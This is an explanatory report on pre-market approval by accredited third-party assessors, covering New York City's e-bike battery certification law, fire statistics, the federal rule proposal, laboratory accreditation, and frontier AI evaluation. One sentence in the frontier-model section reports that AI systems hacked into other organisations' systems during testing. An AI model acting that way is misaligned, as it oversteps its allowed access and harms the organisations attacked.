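# Pre-market approval by accredited third-party assessors, from e-bikes to frontier AI models

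## What pre-market third-party approval is

Under pre-market approval, nobody may sell or release a product until it has passed a required assessment. In third-party approval, a body independent of both the maker and the buyer does the assessment. In the United States, for example, an outside laboratory has to test a new toy before it goes on sale. New York City bans the sale of e-bikes and their batteries without safety certification, and its *Accredited Testing Laboratory List* names laboratories that test to the required standards. In recent years, AI companies, legislators and researchers have discussed whether something similar could apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability.

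### Who does the checking

This kind of checking is a form of conformity assessment, which covers any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by two international standards organisations, classifies assessments by who does them. In first-party assessment, the maker or supplier checks its own product. In second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in using the product, such as a company that sends its own staff to a supplier's factory before placing an order. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

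A consultant whom the maker hires and controls still counts as first party, so bringing in outsiders does not by itself make an assessment independent. ISO/IEC also list regulators among their second-party examples, because regulators represent the people who use the product. They distinguish independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. A laboratory that no manufacturer owns may still favour a pass if it hopes for repeat business.

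Assessors do several different things, and the words for them are easy to confuse.

| Activity | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measuring one or more characteristics by a set procedure | A laboratory raises the pressure in a length of water pipe to see whether it holds |
| Inspection | Examining an item and judging it against requirements, often with professional judgement | An inspector checks a new building against the building code |
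| Audit | Collecting records and other evidence and comparing them with requirements | An auditor goes through a factory's records to see whether its quality controls meet a management standard |
| Certification | A third party's formal statement that a product or system meets a standard | An independent certifier confirms that an appliance qualifies for Energy Star, the US energy-efficiency label |
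| Accreditation | An authoritative body's formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial for a named kind of work | An accreditation body confirms that a laboratory can properly run a particular toy-safety test |

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that testing and inspection only produce information. Somebody still has to decide whether the results satisfy the requirements and, if they do, sign a statement saying so. The statement is called a declaration if the maker signs it and a certification if a third party does. A company can therefore truthfully say that an outside laboratory tested its product even if no third party has certified it.

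### The working parts of an approval regime

A working regime has six parts: a legal trigger, a standard with a pass mark, a competent and independent assessor, a sample and access to it, a decision, and follow-up.

The trigger is the rule that makes assessment compulsory for a defined class of products. Without one, only careful makers have their products tested, and the untested products may well be cheaper. In June 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tried to close such a gap with its proposed *Safety Standard for Lithium-Ion Batteries Used in Micromobility Products* (2026), which would make existing voluntary standards binding, with some changes.

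A standard has to cover the thing people are worried about. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot standard that covers the cord but not the heating element, which will not ensure electrical safety however well the laboratory does its job. They also prefer performance standards to design standards. A performance standard for a water pipe sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and the test method, but lets the manufacturer choose the material. A design standard might require copper of a certain thickness, which rules out a better pipe made of steel. The pass mark matters as much as the coverage, because without one an assessor has no basis for failing a product.

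The assessor needs to be competent and independent of the maker. An incompetent laboratory passes bad products by mistake, and one that depends on the maker has a motive to pass them knowingly. Accreditation exists largely because buyers can rarely tell from a certificate whether the laboratory that issued it is competent and independent.

Laboratories cannot test every unit of a mass-produced product, and many tests destroy the unit, so most regimes rely on a type test, in which a few units represent everything made to the same design. The results may not apply to the other units if the sample is unrepresentative, and a maker who picks the sample can choose good units or build them specially. The US Federal Communications Commission addresses this for radio transmitters by requiring its approved certifiers to keep checking products after certification. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the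 rules cover how many samples the certifiers take and whether they get them from the supplier or the market, and the certifiers report to the commission each year.

ISO/IEC treat the decision to approve or refuse a product as a separate step, after the test and before the certificate. Someone must have the authority to issue a binding refusal. Otherwise the test report is only advice, and the maker may sell the product anyway.

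A certificate describes the product as it was when tested. Approvals need follow-up because designs change, suppliers substitute cheaper components, and manufacturing gradually changes. The body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it. Public authorities also check products already on sale, which is called market surveillance, and have powers such as recall.

### Self-declaration, compulsory testing and government approval

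Regimes differ mainly in who tests and who decides. Cars in the United States are a familiar example of self-declaration. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards but does not approve vehicles. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the manufacturer itself certifies that a vehicle complies, and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA enforces the rules afterwards, through a compliance-testing programme it has run since 1968 and civil penalties of up to $27,168 for each violation. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify owners and provide a remedy.

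Children's products must be tested by a third party. According to CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*, the commission has accepted more than 600 laboratories worldwide for this work. Each laboratory is accredited for specific rules, so a firm may need several to test one toy. After a material change, the firm must have the affected part or the whole product tested again, and products in continuous manufacture also need periodic tests. Once the toy has passed, the manufacturer or importer, rather than the laboratory, writes the Children's Product Certificate. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary this certificate is a declaration, because the company takes responsibility for the claim and uses the laboratory's results as evidence.

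For some products, a government agency decides whether to grant approval. *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes devices that support or sustain human life as high-risk. An implanted pacemaker is one such device. If a device of this kind is not substantially equivalent to certain types already on the market, its maker may not sell it in the United States until the FDA has approved an application. The company has to persuade an FDA official, and a good laboratory report is only part of its case.

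Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, recommend that officials choosing between these approaches weigh the risk and consequences of a non-compliant product against the cost of proving compliance. They call this balance the "confidence point" and acknowledge that it can be estimated but not calculated. Their questions for officials include whether penalties deter violations, whether recalls work, and whether a scientific method exists for determining conformity. Self-declaration suits cases where failure does little harm, or where penalties and recalls are strong enough to make up for the lack of an outside check. Cars belong in the second group. A defective car can kill, but the authorities can trace the manufacturer, fine it and make it fix the vehicles already on the road. The argument for a check before sale is much stronger where harm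 would be irreversible or a recall would come too late.

### Frontier models and their release

Several laws define frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Selling a toy means handing it over, but a developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and let customers use it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can then still alter the model, add safeguards or switch it off. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone can then copy the weights and retrain them for other purposes, and the developer cannot recall them.

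Unlike a toy, an AI model may also endanger the public before its release, while it is still in the laboratory. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites disclosures from the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked into other organisations' systems during testing.

Developers, outside evaluators and governments now all carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. Developers usually test their models under a safety framework, which is their published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. They also bring in outside evaluators. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding this work while questions persisted about the state of the science and the field's independence. Government evaluators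 include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the US center's early-access programme in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*.

The UK institute describes itself as a third-party evaluator, although ISO/IEC's treatment of regulators suggests that a government tester may be closer to a second party. The label probably matters less than what such a body can conclude. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, the institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification. It considered them useful for checking companies' claims, finding weak safeguards and keeping governments informed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that assessors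 still struggle to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, and that experts agree on little about which risks are important. AI assessors are already at work, but without the settled standard or pass mark used in product testing.

The legal requirement for assessment before an AI model's release is also incomplete. The US executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a voluntary pre-release framework. Illinois has legislated for independent audits, which the consultancy ML Strategies describes as a first among the states, but they are annual and not tied to a model's launch.

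### Anthropic's 2024 call for third-party testing

The comparison with product safety had entered AI policy by March 2024, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). Anthropic's own safety framework already committed it to testing its models and deploying only those that passed. It argued that this was not enough, because it depended on single private companies' decisions, and that every frontier developer should face tests the public could trust. It cited food, medicine, cars and aerospace as industries with safety standards and testing regimes, and expected that the law would eventually require some form of third-party testing for AI models to be widely deployed.

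The testing was to have two stages. Developers would first run a fast, automated screen for a wide range of risks, tuned to avoid missing problems even if that meant false alarms. A model that raised concern would then be examined more thoroughly, probably by human experts trying to draw out its full ability. Anthropic wanted a small set of mandatory tests, limited to the largest models, with a period of practice runs beforehand. It suggested starting with national security, testing whether a model could speed up the creation of bioweapons or carry out complex cyberattacks. Private firms might run legally required tests much as accountants audit company books, universities might run others, and government agencies would run a few themselves.

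Anthropic acknowledged that the main trade-off is between accuracy and ease of use, because a test that measures safety badly achieves little and one that is hard to run favours companies with money. It also argued that testing capacity outside the large companies would make it harder for those companies to capture their regulators, which is plausible as long as the testers do not come to depend on the same companies.

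Of the six working parts, the proposal covers the tests and the testers most fully. It names no body that could refuse a release and describes no checks on a model after approval. Anthropic expected to change how it deployed a model if a test found a dangerous capability, which leaves the decision with the developer. The industries the proposal cites also differ in who approves a product. An American carmaker certifies its own cars, while the FDA decides on high-risk medical devices, so pointing to how other industries test their products does not settle which arrangement AI should copy.

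More recently, Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relayed a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

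## Compulsory testing of e-bikes and their batteries

An e-bike is a bicycle with an electric motor and a rechargeable lithium-ion battery. Rules on testing e-bikes mostly aim to prevent fires. New York City made third-party certification compulsory in 2023, several states passed similar laws, and the federal government is working on a rule. The city also counts battery fires, which gives some evidence of the requirement's effect.

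### Thermal runaway

An e-bike battery is a pack of small cells, usually steel cylinders somewhat larger than an AA battery. Each cell supplies about 3.7 volts, so a 48-volt pack needs thirteen in series, and it usually has several such strings connected in parallel. Each cell contains two long coated metal sheets rolled up together, with a thin plastic separator between them and a flammable liquid throughout. Lithium ions move through tiny holes in the separator as the cell charges and discharges.

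If the separator fails, the two sheets can touch and short-circuit the cell. The cell may then produce heat faster than it can shed it, and the rising temperature speeds up the reactions that produce the heat. Engineers call this thermal runaway. The liquid vaporises and burns, the pressure bursts the case, and the cell throws out flames and hot gas. CPSC cites naval tests in which burning cells exceeded 1,000°C. One cell can set off its neighbours until the whole pack is burning.

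Overcharging, crashes, water, heat and age can all start thermal runaway. A well-made pack therefore has a battery management system, a circuit that monitors voltage, current and temperature and disconnects the cells when a reading leaves the safe range. Charging is typically safe only between 0 and 45°C. The circuit cannot stop a runaway that starts with a manufacturing defect inside a cell, such as contamination, a torn electrode or a misaligned layer.

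Buyers see only a battery pack's plastic case, so they can't tell a bad pack from a good one. A bad pack can also work normally for a long time. In one case that CPSC investigated, a self-balancing scooter bought new ran without trouble for about 19 months before it caught fire while charging in a garage. Even a careful buyer could not have spotted the problem. In an apartment building, neighbours who did not choose the risk are also exposed to it.

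### One e-bike under New York City's law

New York City's Local Law 39, which took effect in September 2023, bans the sale, lease or rental of e-bikes, other powered mobility devices and their batteries unless an accredited laboratory has certified them. Gakovic (2023), in *E-Bike/Micromobility Device Safety*, describes the law as the first of its kind and explains the three standards it names. UL 2849 covers the complete electrical system of an e-bike, UL 2272 covers that of e-scooters, hoverboards and similar devices, and UL 2271 covers battery packs sold separately. The non-profit UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) publishes the standards. UL Solutions, the testing company where Gakovic works, certifies products to them, as do other laboratories.

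Suppose a company wants to sell a pedal-assist bike with a 48-volt battery in the city. The bike needs certification to UL 2849, so the company sends a laboratory samples of the electrical system along with the design documents. The battery requirements draw on UL 2271, which requires the individual cells to be separately certified beforehand. The laboratory overcharges, short-circuits, drops, crushes and shakes the pack, and exposes it to water. The pack fails if it catches fire or explodes. For some tests, the laboratory first disables a protective component to check that a single fault does not make the battery dangerous. A 2023 revision raised the voltage used in tests of the protective circuits to allow for misuse, according to ULSE's *Reducing the Risk of E-Bike Fires* (2023).

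These tests are good at exposing a weak design, such as a battery management system that lets the charger overcharge the cells. They are much less likely to catch a rare contaminated cell, because it may be in one of the thousands of packs that the laboratory never receives.

The charger also needs a certificate and must match the battery, since even a well-made charger can ruin a battery if its voltage is too high. The motor controller governs how much current the motor draws. It runs on firmware, so the laboratory assesses the reliability of the firmware as well as the hardware. The laboratory also checks materials, construction, warnings and markings.

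Testing the whole system favours some makers over others. Electric Bike Report points out that a bicycle company that buys a complete system from a supplier such as Bosch can avoid a testing expense that falls on a company combining one firm's motor with another's battery. It also argues that aftermarket batteries cause most of the fires, and that UL 2271, the standard for batteries on their own, is therefore more important. New York City's law covers both whole systems and batteries on their own.

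If the bike meets all the requirements of the UL standard, the certifier issues a certificate, lists the product in its directory and lets the company use its mark. Gakovic stresses that the tests are only part of those requirements.

According to Electric Bike Report, the laboratory work on a battery takes 10 to 12 weeks, long enough for a company to miss a selling season. A failed test means a redesign and further delay. Prices are harder to estimate because they depend on the product and laboratories usually quote for each job. The fee is largely fixed per model, so companies that sell few bikes pay much more per bike. If a laboratory charged $20,000, for instance, a company selling 200 bikes would pay $100 a bike and one selling 20,000 would pay $1.

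### Other jurisdictions

Some governments that accept much the same technical standards disagree about whether the maker can be trusted to apply them.

| Jurisdiction | Requirement before sale | Third party compulsory? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Certification to UL 2849, 2272 or 2271 | Yes | In force since September 2023 |
| New York State | Certification of the battery to a listed UL or European standard | Yes | In force |
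| Illinois | Test by an accredited laboratory | Yes, for the test | In force since January 2026 |
| California | Test by an accredited laboratory | Yes, for the test | In force since January 2026, with rentals to follow in 2028 |
| European Union | Maker's declaration and CE mark | No, for ordinary e-bikes | In force |
| United Kingdom | Maker's declaration and product marking | No, for ordinary e-bikes | In force |
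| China | National standards and state-supervised certification | Yes | In force |
| United States (federal) | Compliance with modified UL standards | Only for children's products | Proposed in June 2026 |

Section 495-a of New York State's General Business Law applies to the battery, not the whole bike. According to the New York State Senate's *Sale of lithium-ion batteries and second-use lithium-ion batteries* (2024), an accredited laboratory must certify the battery, and the certification or the laboratory's name or logo must appear on the product and on its packaging or documents. For e-bikes, the state accepts the European standard EN 15194 as an alternative to the UL standards. The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,000 for a repeat within two years. Each battery counts separately, so a shop with 40 uncertified batteries could owe up to $20,000 the first time.

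Illinois requires a laboratory to test the product and find that it complies, but its law does not mention certification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Manufacture and distribution of low-speed electric bicycles, personal e-mobility devices*, the state will stop accepting the European standard, EN 15194, at the start of 2028, and makers of bikes built to that standard will then need to meet a UL standard. California's Senate Bill 1271, from 2024, also requires testing by an accredited laboratory and accepts the European standard for e-bikes.

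In Europe, a maker of ordinary e-bikes, which have motors of up to 250 watts and stop assisting at 25 km/h, can assess its own product against EN 15194, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark without using an outside laboratory. Faster models need approval from a national authority. The EU's 2023 Batteries Regulation also covers e-bike batteries. It phases in outside checks on matters such as carbon footprint and recycled content, but leaves the maker to assess fire safety. To be sold in New York State, the same bike would need a battery certified by a laboratory.

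The UK also relies on the maker's declaration. The government published guidelines in 2024 on protecting e-bike batteries against thermal runaway, and Parliament gave ministers wider powers over product safety in 2025, but neither step made third-party certification compulsory. British fire brigades attended 1,760 lithium-ion battery fires in 2025, up 147% over three years, according to TechRadar (2026). That figure covers all devices, including vapes and phones.

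China brought e-bikes into its compulsory certification scheme in 2019 and has since added detailed electrical standards. Exponent (2023), an engineering consultancy, describes rules under which a battery must stop charging within one second if the voltage exceeds the maker's limit, and the bike or battery must sound an alarm if a cell gets too hot. A separate mandatory standard for the lithium-ion batteries followed in November 2024. Certification had been compulsory for three years by the first half of 2022, when Exponent reports 8,370 e-bike fires, 31% more than a year earlier. Many of the bikes on the road were older and the dedicated battery standard did not yet exist, so these figures do not show that certification failed, though they suggest it can take years to affect the number of fires.

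### The federal proposal

In the United States, companies recalled more than half a million hoverboards after some began catching fire in 2015, and a voluntary standard, UL 2272, appeared in 2016. A second voluntary standard, UL 2849, followed in January 2020. In December 2022 CPSC wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers urging them to have their products certified, but it had no binding standard to enforce.

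The rule proposed in June 2026 would cover e-bikes, e-scooters, hoverboards, electric skateboards and electric unicycles, as well as replacement batteries, chargers and kits that convert ordinary bicycles to electric ones. CPSC identified 227 incidents between 2019 and 2023 that such a rule might have prevented, with 39 deaths and 181 injuries. In 120 of them, the product was charging. Another 23 fires, which killed four people, started while the product was in storage or not in use. Only four incidents involved homemade batteries, but three people died in them.

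These are minimum figures, because they include only incidents recorded in the commission's databases. New York City had 268 lithium-ion battery fires in 2023, more than the commission found in the whole country over five years, although the city's count is not limited to e-bikes and similar devices.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, CPSC has to rely on a voluntary standard if it deals adequately with the risk and most products are likely to comply. CPSC found that neither condition held. More than three years after UL 2849 was published, only about 11% of e-bikes complied with it. The commission estimated that its rule would cost about $230 per e-bike, nearly a quarter of the price of a $1,000 bike. That cost largely explains why so few makers complied voluntarily.

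CPSC also found the UL standards inadequate. UL 2849 and UL 2271 do not require a tamper-resistant battery case, although UL 2272 does, and people have been hurt or killed while modifying or repairing packs. They also lack UL 2272's test of whether the management system prevents charging while the battery is still too hot from riding. None of the three standards includes a test for connecting a charger with its positive and negative terminals reversed. The proposal would add all of these requirements, along with clearer warning labels. A bike can therefore be properly certified under New York City's law and still lack protections that CPSC considers necessary.

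The proposal would require third-party testing only for the minority of e-bikes that count as children's products. The maker or importer of an adult e-bike would issue its own certificate, based on a reasonable testing programme, and could choose whether to use an outside laboratory. The federal rule would thus set a stricter standard than New York's but have a weaker check on compliance.

That difference matters because a final rule could displace state law. The Consumer Product Safety Act bars states from keeping different safety requirements for a risk that a federal standard covers, unless they obtain an exemption for a stricter one. New York, for example, could probably no longer accept EN 15194, because Bicycle Retailer's *Industry now can comment on CPSC proposed e-mobility device, battery testing standards* (2026) reports that the proposal does not recognise European standards. It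 is less clear whether the duty to use an accredited laboratory would survive. A state could argue that this duty concerns proof of compliance and so does not conflict with the federal standard, but a manufacturer could reply that Congress wanted to prevent such extra burdens.

The rule has moved slowly. The commission approved the proposal more than a year before it was published, and by the time it was published the government had dismantled that commission and introduced a new review procedure. Comments closed on 24 August 2026. CPSC held a hearing in October, where the trade group PeopleForBikes spoke for the industry (Bicycle Retailer, *PeopleForBikes meets with CPSC about concerns over e-motos, battery standards*, 2026). In mid-October, three members of Congress were still pressing the agency to finish the rule (*New York lawmakers press federal agency on e-bike battery safety rule*,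 2026).

The Senate unanimously passed the Setting Consumer Standards for Lithium-Ion Batteries Act on 19 November, after the House approved it by 365 votes to 42 in April 2025. The bill would give CPSC 180 days from enactment to set binding standards, according to *Gillibrand, Schumer Pass Lithium-Ion Battery Bill To Prevent Future Deadly Fires* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. Project Euthyna's *E-bike battery safety bill clears Congress, heading to the President's desk* (2026) says the rule would require compliance with the joint US–Canadian UL standards. CPSC judged those standards inadequate, although the bill provides for later updates, according to Bicycle Retailer's *Federal lithium-ion battery safety standards bill one step closer to passage* (2026).

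The bill was awaiting the president's signature on 30 November, and the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026) does not include it among the five bills listed as signed on 2 December. Hawkins (2026), in *Why Is the US Regulating E-Bike and Scooter Batteries?*, says that under CPSC's own proposal companies would have 180 days to comply after a final rule was published. If the commission used all the time the bill allows and kept that grace period, the requirements would apply about a year after enactment.

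### Fires in New York City before and after the law

New York City's fire department, the FDNY, attributed 13 fires to lithium-ion batteries in 2019, according to FireRescue1. WNYC's *As battery fires increase* (2022) reported that the department had counted 188 in 2022 by mid-November, more than four times the 2020 total. The table gives figures for later years. The law took effect in September 2023.

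| Year | Fires | Non-structural fires | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 100 | not available | 79 | 4 |
| 2022 | 220 | 58 | 147 | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 90 | 124 by November | 18 |
| 2024 | 277 | 133 | 68 by mid-September | 6 |
| 2025 | 241 by early November | not available | not available | 1 |
| 2026, to early November | 406 | 61% of fires to mid-October | 70 | 9 |

The 2022 totals come from Bicycle Retailer (2023), and the 2021 figures are Gakovic's combined totals for 2021 and 2022 minus those 2022 totals. The fires and deaths for 2023 and 2024 come from FDNY (2025), which defines non-structural fires as those outside an apartment, business or home. The partial injury count for 2023 comes from Fox 5 NY's *FDNY pushes 'Take Charge' campaign to warn of lithium-ion battery dangers*, and the one for 2024 comes from citymeetings.nyc's *Impact of FDNY's efforts on lithium-ion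 battery fire incidents* (2024). The single death in 2025 comes from FireRescue1's *FDNY reports NYC's first Li-ion battery fire death of 2026* (2026).

The counts for 2026 are less settled. EconoTimes' *New York City Battery Fires Reach 406 as Council Sets Safety Hearing* (2026) reports the City Council's total of 406 fires and nine deaths, and the mayor's office's count of 401 fires and six deaths from a week earlier. The nine deaths probably exclude those from a fire in Brooklyn on 5 November that killed six people. Firefighters found e-bikes at the scene, but the cause was still under investigation in mid-November.

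### How much certification explains

Deaths fell by two thirds between 2023 and 2024, the law's first full year, but the number of fires rose slightly. Certification is meant to stop batteries from catching fire, so if it had caused the drop in deaths, one would expect fires to have fallen too.

More of the fires did happen outdoors, where they are much less likely to kill anyone. Indoor fires fell from 178 to 144, while outdoor fires rose from 90 to 133. This shift has no obvious connection to laboratory certification, and FDNY took it as a sign that people were following its advice to store and charge batteries outside.

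Two months after the law took effect, the fire department also launched a safety campaign, and it spent $1 million on advertising. Its task force inspected 585 e-bike shops in 2024, a quarter more than the year before, and issued 426 summonses, 138 violation orders and 32 criminal summonses. It also worked with the buildings department to order people out of seven dangerous premises. The task force responds to complaints about mobility batteries within 12 hours, according to an FDNY (2025) report to the city. The fire commissioner credited inspections and public messaging when he told the council about the fall in deaths, according to citymeetings.nyc's *FDNY reports significant reduction in lithium-ion battery fire fatalities* (2025). The inspections partly enforce the certification law, so their effect is hard to separate from the law's when, for example, a shop stops selling uncertified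 batteries after a summons.

2023 was also an unusually deadly year. About ten people died for every 100 indoor fires, compared with fewer than four in 2022 and just over four in 2024. A few fires that each kill several people can double a year's total, and an exceptionally bad year will usually be followed by a better one whatever the government does. Deaths in 2024 were no lower than in 2022, the last full year before the law.

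Some evidence favours the law. Fires in New York more than doubled between 2021 and 2022 but then grew much more slowly. *'Everyone Should Be Furious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) quotes a battery-safety entrepreneur who calls 2023 to 2025 "almost a flat line". Over roughly the same period, fires more than doubled in the UK, which has no such law. The comparison is rough, because the British figures cover many more kinds of device and New York's e-bike boom came early, but certification may be part of the reason growth slowed in New York.

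That makes the increase in 2026 harder to explain. The council's figures imply 68% more fires by early November than in the same period of 2025. NIST estimates that the number of fires from consumer lithium-ion batteries is growing by about 10% a year nationally. At that rate, the city's 268 fires in 2023 would have risen to about 357 in 2026, but the actual number passed 400 with nearly two months of the year left.

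Lebowitz's sources blame old batteries. Many cheap, uncertified ones were sold before the law, and lithium-ion batteries deteriorate each time they are charged. The law applies to sales, so it did nothing about the batteries already in people's homes. Disposal is a growing problem too. Garbage trucks had 87 battery fires in about the first nine months of 2026. The sanitation department's own trucks had 76 of them, compared with 55 in all of 2025.

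Old stock can explain only part of the increase. A delivery worker may charge a battery more than once a day, and a typical pack lasts for 500 to 1,000 charges, so the heaviest users have probably replaced their batteries at least once since September 2023. Either some of those replacements were uncertified, or certified batteries are also failing as they age. Some shops do still sell uncertified batteries. A two-month sweep of more than 200 shops in autumn 2026 found 136 violations, including uncertified batteries, according to FireRescue1's *NYC e-bike shop sweep finds 136 violations amid deadly battery fires* (2026). Some of the violations were for illegally fast bikes, so the number of uncertified batteries is unclear. Uncertified products can also reach buyers through online sales or under counterfeit marks. Investigators recovered a charger with a fake UL mark at a Queens fire that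 killed a 19-year-old and a 7-year-old in April 2023, according to the firefighters' union IAFF (2026).

The fire department's published totals do not separate certified batteries from uncertified ones. The city could compare their fire rates if investigators recorded the certification and age of each burnt battery where they could, and if the city estimated how many of each kind were in use. A low rate among certified batteries would suggest that the city should concentrate on removing uncertified ones. If certified batteries caught fire almost as often as uncertified ones once they were a few years old, the standard would need tougher ageing tests, and more shop inspections would help little.

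## How product-testing bodies are accredited

An e-bike certificate in New York City depends on a chain of organisations. A government requires a test and decides whose accreditation it will trust, an accreditation body examines laboratories, and the laboratories examine products. Each organisation vouches only for the next one in the chain. An accreditation body can confirm that a laboratory can competently run crush and overcharge tests on batteries, but it does not assess the batteries themselves.

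### Four standards and an international arrangement

Accreditation bodies generally get their authority from government and follow ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO, 2017), which requires them to have a legally enforceable agreement with every laboratory they accredit. The laboratory must give assessors access to its premises, records and staff, let them watch it work, and report significant changes, such as a new owner, without delay. If it tests at a customer's site, its contract with the customer must give assessors access to that site. The laboratory must not imply that the accreditation body has approved a product.

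Testing laboratories follow ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which covers competence, impartiality and consistent operation. Under the standard, a laboratory must keep looking for threats to its impartiality, including those from its ownership, finances, contracts and sales commissions, and show how it removes or reduces each one. It must also keep customers' information confidential unless the customer agrees to disclosure or the law requires it, so it normally discloses a failed test only to the manufacturer.

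ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspection bodies. The 2012 edition had three classes of independence, two of them for in-house inspectors. The March 2026 edition has only two, type A and "non-A", according to *Publication of the new international standards* by EA, the association of European accreditation bodies. The new edition also tightens the rules on unusual inspection methods, software and remote tools. Inspection bodies have until 27 March 2029 to meet it. In the UK, those that miss the date will have their accreditation listed as suspended for up to six months, according to *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 17020:2026* by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

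Product certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17065. Under the 2012 edition, whoever decides whether to certify a product must not have evaluated it. For example, a laboratory engineer who has spent weeks helping a manufacturer through its tests cannot also sign the certificate. A revision is nearly finished, and the German standards institute DIN (2026) took comments on the final draft until 28 October.

Accreditation bodies mostly check each other. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran this system internationally for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran it for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which is registered in New Zealand, replaced both on 1 January 2026. Its members evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass join an arrangement to recognise each other's accreditations.

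Peer evaluation puts experts in charge, but evaluators know they will be evaluated in turn, which may discourage harsh findings. The arrangement doesn't bind regulators, who can add their own conditions or ignore it. Some have to update their rules to refer to it. CPSC's regulations, for example, still named the ILAC arrangement in February 2026. Existing accreditations remain valid during the changeover, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026).

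### One laboratory's route to accreditation

A laboratory that wants to test children's e-scooters needs to run abuse tests on the batteries and check that lead in the metal parts is within the US limit of 100 parts per million.

The laboratory first defines its scope, which is the list of tests it wants accreditation for. A laboratory accredited to test for lead but not to test batteries can't present its battery results as accredited. Under NVLAP, the US government's own accreditation programme, a laboratory may use the NVLAP mark only for work within its scope (NIST, 2020).

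Next, the laboratory has to show that its methods work. If it uses a published method, it must show that its staff and equipment can carry the method out properly. If it invents or adapts a method, it must validate the method, which means showing that it is adequate for the intended use. ISO gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which needs separate validation before it is used on human blood serum.

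Laboratories can measure lead by dissolving a small sample in acid and analysing the solution. A quicker way is to point an X-ray instrument at the part and read the radiation that comes back. When CPSC wrote its laboratory rules, one commenter asked it to let laboratories grind up plated metal and X-ray the powder. CPSC refused in *Requirements Pertaining to Third Party Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2013) because nobody had validated the method for ground metal, which scatters X-rays differently from solid metal and has air between the grains. It also refused to allow X-ray tests on whole plated metal, because the rays penetrate only a short way and the plating can hide lead in the metal underneath.

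Even a valid method has some measurement uncertainty, so the laboratory needs a decision rule for results close to the limit. Suppose the limit for lead in a part is 100 ppm and the laboratory measures 96 ppm, plus or minus 8 ppm. Under a simple rule, the part passes because 96 is below 100. Under a stricter rule, the whole range must be below the limit, so the part fails, as would any part measuring above 92 ppm. If the regulator has not set the rule, two competent laboratories could give opposite verdicts on the same measurement.

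Uncertainty is harder to express for many battery tests, where the pack either catches fire or doesn't. The uncertainty comes mainly from the test conditions. If the chamber is a few degrees cooler than its display shows, a pack that should have failed may pass. ILAC (2021) acknowledged in its guidance that some fields of testing are much better than others at evaluating uncertainty.

The laboratory must also set out the education, training and experience that each job requires, supervise its staff, and authorise particular people to carry out tests, analyse results and approve reports. Staff need to know how to follow instructions and understand what a deviation from them means. For example, if a battery's temperature sensor comes loose halfway through a test, someone has to know whether the result is still valid.

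Accreditation bodies also want evidence from outside the laboratory. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same or similar items to several laboratories and compares their results against criteria set in advance. A common score is

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation set for the exercise

A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one above 3 or below −3 is unsatisfactory. If the assigned value is 90 ppm and the standard deviation is 5 ppm, a laboratory that reports 103 ppm scores 2.6. This score is a warning that the laboratory should look for a cause, such as a badly calibrated instrument.

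Lead is well suited to comparisons between laboratories because an organiser can prepare a uniform batch of metal and send every laboratory a piece. Batteries are more difficult because the first test can destroy a pack, so each laboratory needs its own, as similar to the others as possible. If one pack burns and another survives, the cause may be a difference between the packs or between the laboratories.

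A team of assessors then visits the laboratory. The team usually includes technical experts in the particular tests, and it may interview staff, go through old files and watch a test from start to finish. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, NVLAP can require a second visit, at the laboratory's expense, if assessors find substantial problems on the first. NVLAP reviews the assessor's final report and the laboratory's response before deciding whether to accredit the laboratory.

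After accrediting a laboratory, the accreditation body reassesses it regularly, sometimes without warning. If the laboratory's work deteriorates, the body can suspend the accreditation, remove particular tests from its scope, or withdraw it. The laboratory must promptly tell the customers affected.

### Three public systems

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) relies heavily on accreditation bodies, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assesses laboratories itself. In the European Union, national authorities designate "notified bodies" to carry out the outside checks that product law requires. This system is most demanding for medical devices.

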